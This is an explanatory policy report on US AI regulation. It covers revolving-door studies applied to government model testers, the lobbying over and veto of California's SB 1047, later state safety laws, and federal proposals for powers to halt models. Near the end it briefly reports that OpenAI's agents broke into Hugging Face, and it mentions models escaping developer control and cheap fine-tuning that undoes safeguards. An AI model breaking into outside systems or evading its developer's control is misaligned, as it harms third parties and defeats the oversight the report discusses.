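Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the US stock market, seem to have behaved differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. They measured how hard the lawyers had pressed each case, for example by whether the commission named the chief executive as a defendant and how much money it recovered. Overall, the results fitted the idea that lawyers enforce the law aggressively to show future employers what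 they can do, though the researchers also found some signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

The law firms that hire these lawyers have a special reason to value toughness, because clients pay the firms for protection from the commission. A lawyer who has won hard cases against companies is therefore worth more to a firm. A strict commission also brings the firms more clients. A patent examiner's future employer, by contrast, benefits straight away when the examiner approves its application.

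Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of public CVs to track staff moving between banks and their regulators, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. More staff left regulators for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and more people joined regulators then too. If staff were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi think a better explanation is that banks hire people who understand complicated rules, and need them most when regulators are enforcing those rules. The study doesn't compare how one regulator treated different banks, so it could miss favours to a particular future employer. It also found that regulators lost more staff in booms and had increasing trouble keeping their best-educated people.

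### Which findings apply to AI?

The patent and credit-rating studies are the closest match for the people who test AI models for the government. A tester decides how many hours to spend trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model, which tricks to try, and whether to call the result "limited" or "serious". Few outsiders would notice a slightly generous choice, and the company whose model is being tested may be offering several times a government salary. If testers were lenient, the commerce secretary would receive a lower estimate of the danger and might decline to order a halt without thinking about donors or his own next job. In the earlier formula, the revolving door would lower *p*, the official's estimate of the danger, without raising the political price.

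Unlike a patent decision, a halt order is rare and public, and a senior official usually signs it. Someone like Lutnick, who was a rich financier before he took office, has little need for a job at an AI company. The expert staff who advise him face stronger career pressure.

The strictness that deHaan and colleagues found is less likely to carry over to AI. No large group of employers gains from strict AI testing the way defence lawyers gain from strict enforcement, although AI companies employ lawyers and lobbyists to deal with the government and might value an official with a reputation for rigour. Such a group could develop if companies were required to hire outside auditors, which the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 only encourages. For now, the companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them altogether. An auditor who depends on a few such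 clients also has a reason to be lenient.

Lucca and colleagues' findings about staffing probably apply, and may be the most urgent. AI is booming, and an office with $10 million a year can't match the companies' pay. It may lose its best people just as models are becoming more dangerous, even if no one who leaves has done anything improper.

When officials have only a few possible future employers, recommending a halt could reduce their later earnings very little or a great deal. Suppose an official expects that any of five AI companies would pay her $300,000 a year more than the government does for five years, or $1.5 million in all. If she recommends halting one company's model and only that company holds it against her, she loses almost nothing, because the other four would still hire her and one may even be pleased to see a rival in trouble. If all five regard her as an enemy of the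 industry, she loses the whole $1.5 million. Patent examiners and bank regulators rarely risk being rejected by every employer, because they can choose from many firms.

These numbers are invented, but the companies don't seem to behave as a bloc when they hire. They compete fiercely for researchers, and some of their staff want stricter rules. Anthropic hired Kelly after she had run the testing institute, which shows that work on safety testing needn't deter every company from hiring someone. It doesn't show that she favoured Anthropic while she was there, and the institute had no power to block a model anyway.

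The studies offer little evidence on whether officials keep the outlook of a former employer, which is the more relevant worry about Sacks and Krishnan. The limited evidence from AI is mixed. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, has warned that the government may use export controls on AI companies that don't cooperate, so a background in technology evidently doesn't make every official reluctant to coerce a technology company.

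The law deals with only part of the problem. The conflict-of-interest statute also covers job negotiations, so a tester discussing a job with OpenAI must stay out of matters affecting OpenAI. It doesn't cover a tester who merely hopes for an offer, and the patent examiners were lenient even towards firms that never hired them. Bans on lobbying after leaving office don't help either, because they take effect after the tester has written the report.

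Publishing the test results would be a better safeguard. Outside researchers could then repeat the tests and notice if one company's models kept getting unusually favourable reports, although with so few models to compare, their evidence could never be as strong as the patent study's. The centre's decision to stop publishing makes this check impossible. It would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if the White House changed a finding to help a company it liked or hurt one it disliked.

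## How was California's SB 1047 fought, and why was it vetoed?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut those models down, and it would have let the state attorney general sue developers whose safety work fell short. OpenAI, Google, Meta, leading venture capitalists and the main business associations all opposed it. The legislature passed it anyway, which left the decision to Newsom for a month. The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future didn't exist until a year later, so the pressure on him came from letters, lobbyists and fellow Democrats.

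### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Probably no model then in use was large enough, since in June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had put the most advanced models at about a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

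Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", and write a safety plan describing when it would use that capability. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself, and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down their customers' models.

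The bill would have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. They would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident. The bill would also have forbidden them to stop employees or contractors from reporting dangers to the state, or to punish those who did.

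The attorney general would have had to go to court to get a model shut down, because no official could have ordered it alone. If a violation had caused injury or damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a covered model trained from scratch, those maximums would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction over any violation, even before anyone was harmed. Releasing an unreasonably risky model was a violation, so a judge could have taken one off the market. That would have been close to a halt order, and the company could not have claimed that it had no means of complying, because the bill required developers to be able to shut their models down.

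### The campaign

The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a bill's sponsors promote it and help to shape it. Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that wrote the largest companies' own promises into law, according to a press release from his office. The companies had promised the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, LAist notes. But a company could sincerely keep that promise and still oppose the law, because it can revise a voluntary promise that proves awkward, and an attorney general generally can't seek an injunction to enforce one.

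The California Chamber of Commerce, an early opponent, complained in April of "confusing and infeasible requirements" and said that the federal government should handle the matter (CalChamber, 2024). It also identified a real flaw in the bill, which then let developers escape most of its duties by determining, before training began, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The chamber called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In June, after the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, the Assembly committee accepted the point and removed the exemption.

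Start-up investors joined the opposition that summer. Y Combinator organized a letter from founders, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly against the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), Meta's Rob Sherman said the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" and endanger the open models that small businesses depend on.

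Anthropic took a position between the two sides. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) said it didn't support the bill as written but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require safety plans without dictating their contents, and to hold developers responsible mainly after a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic now funds campaigns for stricter rules, but here it lobbied to narrow a safety bill that would have applied to it.

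The Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill in mid-August, with amendments that met many of Anthropic's demands. The vote followed party lines, according to KQED. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic (2024)). He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he thought had recognized too late how much a clumsy rule could harm their cause.

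The amendments didn't win over the other large opponents. OpenAI still wanted the federal government to regulate AI and said the bill created legal uncertainty. On August 22 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Newsom for a veto, saying the requirements were "premature" and duplicated federal efforts (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024)). No amendment could have satisfied opponents who thought states shouldn't regulate advanced models at all.

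Some of the most damaging opposition came from Newsom's own party. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement the next day. Elon Musk supported the bill, writing on X on August 26 that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it. The bill stood to cover his company xAI, but also OpenAI, the rival he was suing. His support was consistent with his signing of the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

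Some employees of the leading firms disagreed with their employers. In September, at least 113 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### What the amendments changed

The table compares the Assembly committee's June text with the bill that reached Newsom. In its July letter, Anthropic still objected to the June wording on every item in the table except shutdown and audits, so the legislature must have made most of these changes in August.

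SB 1047 before and after the summer's amendments

| Subject | June text | Final text | Objection behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | training, "a covered model", and modified versions the developer controls | only training and models the developer controls | CalChamber and open-source developers: nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded |
| Safety standard | "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "reasonable care" to avoid it | Anthropic: best practices don't exist yet |
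| Regulator | a new Frontier Model Division | an existing agency and a nine-member board | Anthropic and others: broad powers, little expertise |
| Compliance reports | under penalty of perjury | a signed statement, with no mention of perjury | Y Combinator: prison for developers |
| Court orders | shutdown or deletion of the model's weights, after harm or an imminent threat | injunctions and "any other relief"; no mention of deletion | Anthropic: deletion destroys a very costly asset |
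| Fine-tuned models | covered above 3 × 10²⁵ operations | covered only if the work also cost over $10 million | Anthropic: the rules should reach only well-resourced companies |
| Prices | public, uniform prices for models and computing power | no rule | Anthropic: nothing to do with catastrophes |
| Audits | a certificate before release, from 2028 | a yearly audit from 2026, with no certificate | none in the letters quoted here |

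Anthropic's letter listed six main changes. The final bill included three of them: it dropped the new division and the pricing rule, and it made the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care. It partly included a fourth by limiting the largest penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, while keeping injunctions available for any violation. It left out the other two, so cloud companies would still have had to check their largest customers' identities, and the whistleblower rules stayed broad. Amodei described the result as "halfway" between the original bill and Anthropic's version, which seems fair.

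Anthropic can't take all the credit for the changes, because other critics wanted some of the same things. Maginative, a technology site, reported the concern that the proposed division would lack the expertise for such a fast-moving field. But the episode shows what a leading firm can gain by offering conditional support. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, which could only hope for a veto, Anthropic got a bill it could accept if the governor signed it.

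### Prison, start-ups and open models

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill's June text did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an executive would have risked prosecution for lying about the company's tests, but not for honestly misjudging a model. The final text that reached Newsom had no sworn certificate and gave the attorney general only civil remedies, so the claim no longer had any basis in the bill.

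A start-up that couldn't spend $100 million on computing power for a single model, or $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's, had no developer's duties under the final bill. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum. Start-ups had more reason to worry in the spring. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the spring text, the bill then also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as the giant ones, and an efficient small company might have built one. By August, the main risk to start-ups was that Meta would stop releasing the free models on which many of them built their products.

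When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't take those copies back. CalChamber argued in the spring that the shutdown duty would therefore make open release impossible. The committee narrowed the duty in June and told open-source developers that the models they download would contain no "immutable kill switch". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the final text limited the duty to models under the developer's control.

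That solved the open-source developers' legal problem, but the shutdown duty would have done nothing about a dangerous model whose weights were already public, which is the case where the public might need it most. For open models the bill relied instead on its ban on unreasonable risk, which a developer had to comply with before release, taking into account what other people might do to the model afterwards.

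Changing a model's behaviour can take very little data. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens. A stranger might begin to undo a model's safeguards with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used, and the original developer could still be answerable for the result. The committee wrote that it wasn't clear that developers could guarantee safety under such conditions. The bill's final wording is also unclear. On one reading, the developer is responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap changes that critics feared most.

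The bill would still have let developers publish the weights of any model below its threshold, and of any model above it that couldn't help someone kill large numbers of people. It would probably have stopped them from publishing a model above the threshold that could, because no safeguard would reliably survive the release of the weights. Wiener's side could call that the purpose of the law, but Meta had built its AI strategy on open release and had good reason to see it as a serious restriction on its future models.

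The bill had other honest critics. Amodei said that letting the attorney general seek injunctions before any harm occurred could be a "vector for overreach". California elects its attorney general, so an ambitious one might sue an unpopular company for political gain. The $100 million minimum would also have become less useful over time. The committee noted that if computing became cheap enough, dangerous models could cost less than that and escape the law until the legislature acted again.

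### What the lobbying filings show

Google reported more than $10.7 million of lobbying in California between July and September 2024, the largest quarterly total by any company or group in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). Little of this went toward fighting SB 1047. Google passed $9.75 million of it to two groups: the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association received the rest. They spent nearly all of that money on a campaign against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for Google's other lobbying in the state that quarter, including its opposition to SB 1047.

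Amazon spent over $918,000 in the same quarter, according to LAist, but the journalism bills threatened it too. KQED reports that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, so it was new to state politics when it began its most prominent state fight.

California requires employers of lobbyists to report their total lobbying spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. The filings therefore can't show what Google or the bill's three sponsors spent on SB 1047. The sponsors also had wealthy backers. Open Philanthropy, which funded the Georgetown think tank that supplied advisers to the Biden White House, lists grants to the Center for AI Safety, whose action fund co-sponsored the bill. But the opponents' most effective tactics were probably public letters and winning the support of senior Democrats, which cost little and would barely appear in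 lobbying totals.

### The votes and the veto message

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for it. That evening, Ghaffary (2024) reported the vote in Bloomberg as 41 to 9, probably because other members added their votes later. The Senate gave final approval the next day. The Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed there to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house.

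Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that it singled out models by their size and cost, so it might miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored how people used models, and so applied strict standards to large systems even when they were doing something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks. He still wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and might well have to act alone, without Congress.

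According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener had a point, because if small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to regulate them as well, and the veto kept the bill's rules from applying to models of any size. But Newsom's narrower objection to the threshold was sound, since the state agency couldn't have extended the rules to a cheap but dangerous model unless the legislature first changed the $100 million minimum.

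### Why Newsom refused

The threshold probably wasn't the deciding reason for the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a successor bill that also selects models by the computing power used to train them. He more likely objected to how much SB 1047 demanded of the companies. His veto message doesn't mention the shutdown duty or the injunctions, so there is no direct evidence that he vetoed the bill over the power to stop a model.

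Newsom's political ambitions could also explain the veto, and they would have given him reasons to reject the bill even if no one had lobbied him. He couldn't run for governor again, and many Democrats expected him to run for president. He began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If he planned to campaign on that record, he would have hesitated to sign a law that those companies said would drive them away. He might also have wanted their executives' donations later.

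Prominent AI researchers disagreed about the bill, and a governor who was sincerely unsure whom to believe could have decided to wait. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose work helped start the modern boom in image recognition, opposed it in *Fortune*, and after the veto Newsom chose her to help the state write "workable guardrails". Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her start-up, World Labs. She may well have held the same opinion without its money, but her role shows how an investor can have financial ties to an official adviser without any lobbying.

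Letters from Democrats in Congress made the veto politically safe, whatever the members' reasons for writing them. If Newsom had signed, he would have gone against Pelosi and several of the state's best-known representatives on technology. The veto mainly disappointed Wiener and the advocacy groups, who had few ways to punish Newsom. Another release from Wiener's office claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill in polls, but probably few Californians would have chosen a candidate over it in 2024. The members of Congress may have been repeating what technology companies in their districts had told them, or they may have wanted Congress to write the rules.

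The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the industry's opposition. A bill on discrimination by AI systems failed that year, but it had broader opposition. KQED notes that it faced nearly 100 companies from many industries, including Pfizer and the dating app Bumble, as well as the technology companies. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he was willing to regulate the industry. But those bills dealt with specific, known risks such as deepfakes, and none gave the state a comparable power over a leading firm's most capable model.

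Lobbying probably contributed to the veto by making a popular bill look divisive and by giving Newsom arguments he could repeat in public. There is no evidence that a donor threatened him or promised him anything. He agreed with Wiener about the danger but still refused to sign, so he partly resembles the official who thinks a halt order is justified but is afraid to give it. But Newsom was deciding on a permanent law covering models that mostly didn't exist yet, and a governor can believe in the danger and still think the law is a bad one.

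## What became of the power to stop a model in later bills?

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted AI safety laws since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. None of the three lets officials keep a model off the market on the grounds that it is too dangerous. New York's legislature voted for a ban on releasing such models, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed it. Members of Congress have since put emergency halt powers into several federal bills, some of which would override state laws in return. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

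### Three state laws

The comparison below relies mainly on two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Three state AI safety laws, from early text to final law

| Law | Early text | Final law | Ban on releasing dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (signed September 2025) | whistleblower protection; a public computing cluster | adds published safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports; fines up to $1 million | never in the bill |
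| New York, RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended March 2026) | safety plans; yearly outside audits; employee protection; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | California-style frameworks and reports; no audits or special employee protection; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | in the bill, then removed |
| Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026) | modelled on the California and New York laws | the same duties, plus yearly outside audits from 2028; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | none |

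Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The version of SB 53 that the California Senate first passed dealt with whistleblowers and public computing, and the Assembly added the safety duties in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener hadn't included a release ban, so the companies had none to lobby against. He presumably wanted a bill that Newsom would sign, so the 2024 veto of SB 1047 probably did more than any lobbying in 2025 to keep the power to stop a model out of SB 53.

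Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a small part of this, since the law lets a company meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom offered the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

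New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to National Law Review, such harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human involvement. The state attorney general could presumably have asked a court to enforce the ban by blocking a release.

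Technology companies lobbied for changes, and Hochul signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. They replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, is tougher in a few places. Companies must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a new state office can write further reporting rules. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one of the most advanced models) in New York until it has filed an ownership statement and paid a fee. This technically bars release until the developer complies, but any company can do so by filing the statement and paying the fee, however dangerous its model is.

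Hochul had political reasons to be careful that December. Leading the Future had begun its campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, and President Trump had just signed an executive order against state AI laws. She also had a practical reason to copy California, because companies can comply more easily with similar laws than with different ones. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered most to her.

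Illinois's SB 315 restored the outside audit that New York had dropped. Developers must give the auditor unredacted documents, and the auditor must report whether they substantially complied with the law, according to Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source developers (Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*). Safety experts told WIRED that the bill would be the country's leading check on the big AI companies (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). But each company writes its own safety framework, so a company that promises little could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model.

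The fines wouldn't stop a release either. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion works out to $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Even the $30 million fine in New York's original bill would have been less than four hours' revenue. A company that wanted to release a model could treat a fine of this size as a business expense, which it can't do with a court order.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

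OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, while the bill was before the legislature. NBC News later found that the company had sent sweeping subpoenas to more of its critics than previously reported, including the San Francisco Foundation, a 76-year-old charity. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes the subpoenas as an unsuccessful attempt to find links to Elon Musk.

Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding a group that had taken Musk's side. That is a reasonable question for a defendant, but Nathan Calvin of Encode said the subpoena also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, which have much less to do with Musk's lawsuit. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the subpoenas an attempt to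 "bully nonprofit critics", and even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said the one to Encode "doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, and Encode has kept campaigning. But the subpoenas could have discouraged smaller groups, for which a few weeks of legal work is a serious expense. An official considering a halt order may rely on such groups to defend it in public, so pressure on them can make the order politically harder to issue even if nobody has threatened the official.

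### The fight over state laws

Technology companies and their trade groups have meanwhile pushed for preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the first serious attempt in 2025, with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the Republican budget bill. Budget bills have to deal with money, so the moratorium was tied to broadband grants. States that regulated AI heavily would have lost access to $500 million for AI projects, and Democrats argued that the wording also put those states' existing grants at risk (*Scalise*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025).

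On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. But according to Transformer, he hadn't been able to find 50 votes for the moratorium.

That November, Trump urged Republicans to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, or pass it separately. Public Citizen described the opposing coalition as Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, doctors and child-safety organizations (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025)). Several Republican governors also objected. By early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

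Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some leftover broadband money. It couldn't cancel state laws, because only Congress can preempt them (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026).

The administration could still put pressure on the states. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The letter very probably contributed to its defeat. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder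 one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)), though Colorado's legislators may have had their own doubts about the old law.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for a federal AI law. The framework would preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" but leave states free to protect children, apply general consumer law and decide where data centres may go (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The White House also opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI broadly.

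Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June that would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and, on July 23, introduced a separate safety bill, the FRONTIER Act. House committees approved some of the other bills, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

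The November elections changed the bargaining. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January and a House majority of at least 86, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws survive, which lawyers call floor preemption. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the change. Senate Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

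### Why Congress refused and the White House agreed

The industry lost in Congress partly because it asked members to remove protections without offering any in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Roll Call the main objection was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". A broad moratorium also threatened laws on chatbots for children, deepfakes and much else, so groups that rarely agree united against it. Senators from both parties would have had to explain to their governors why their states' laws no longer applied.

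The industry's economic case was also weaker than it sounded. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects if companies adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's better argument is about conflicting rules. Its president, Matt Schruers, cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages and also restrict the personal information they may keep to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

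An executive order needs only the president's signature, so the industry had to persuade far fewer people than in Congress. Trump already wanted one national standard, two of his advisers came from technology investing, and AI executives were among his largest donors. The industry also got less than it could have from Congress, since an order can threaten states but can't repeal their laws. Halt orders don't need a vote in Congress either, so the industry's influence may be strongest over those decisions. But because so few people hold that power, a company has few defenders if the president turns against it.

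### The halt powers in federal bills

As states dropped the idea of blocking a model, members of Congress took it up. The main proposals appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026); Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report; Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026); and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

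Federal proposals for a power to stop a model

| Proposal | Who could stop it | On what grounds | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | the commerce secretary | imminent catastrophic risk | no new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Senate talks, September | the federal government; the company could sue | a release that the government judges unsafe | overridden |
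| Anthropic's draft, November | a federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | a foreseeable, near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | partly overridden |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | the federal government, through an emergency power | serious and immediate danger | stronger laws survive |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Senate talks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress set up an agency to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Homeland Security shutdown power in Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

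Trahan and Obernolte's July text sets out the procedure in the most detail. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety work continuously. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then make a preliminary determination and suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and could last up to 90 days. Renewing it would require a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

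This procedure would make an order politically easier to issue. An official who acted on an outside expert's referral could share the blame for a false alarm, and one who ignored it would have to explain why if the model did harm. The weakness is that the developer chooses and presumably pays the assessor. Trahan and Obernolte anticipated this problem, since their text would require annual reports to Congress on whether these organizations were independent of the industry.

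The bill would also restrict the government by making its emergency procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as access by foreigners, so companies wouldn't be fully protected from a repeat of the June order. Breaking an emergency order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day. That is only about 5 percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue, but deliberate violations would also be crimes, which executives would take more seriously.

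Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to halt a model. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, having lost two models to a confidential letter in June. The rule would also protect its rivals, and a judge's approval could make an order easier to defend. But a hearing takes time, and there may be little of it if a model is escaping its developer's control.

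### Does support bind the companies?

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and asked Congress for mandatory rules on the most capable models. The request came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day (The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). OpenAI admitted that it had previously declined to support some of the four, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had lobbied against some of them.

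On the favourable reading, OpenAI had changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, and was asking for rules that could hurt it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists evaluation gates before release among the company's requests. If Congress wrote those gates into law, OpenAI could finish a costly model and be unable to sell it. OpenAI also wants governments to define the conditions that would justify slowing or stopping the development of systems that nobody can make safe, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

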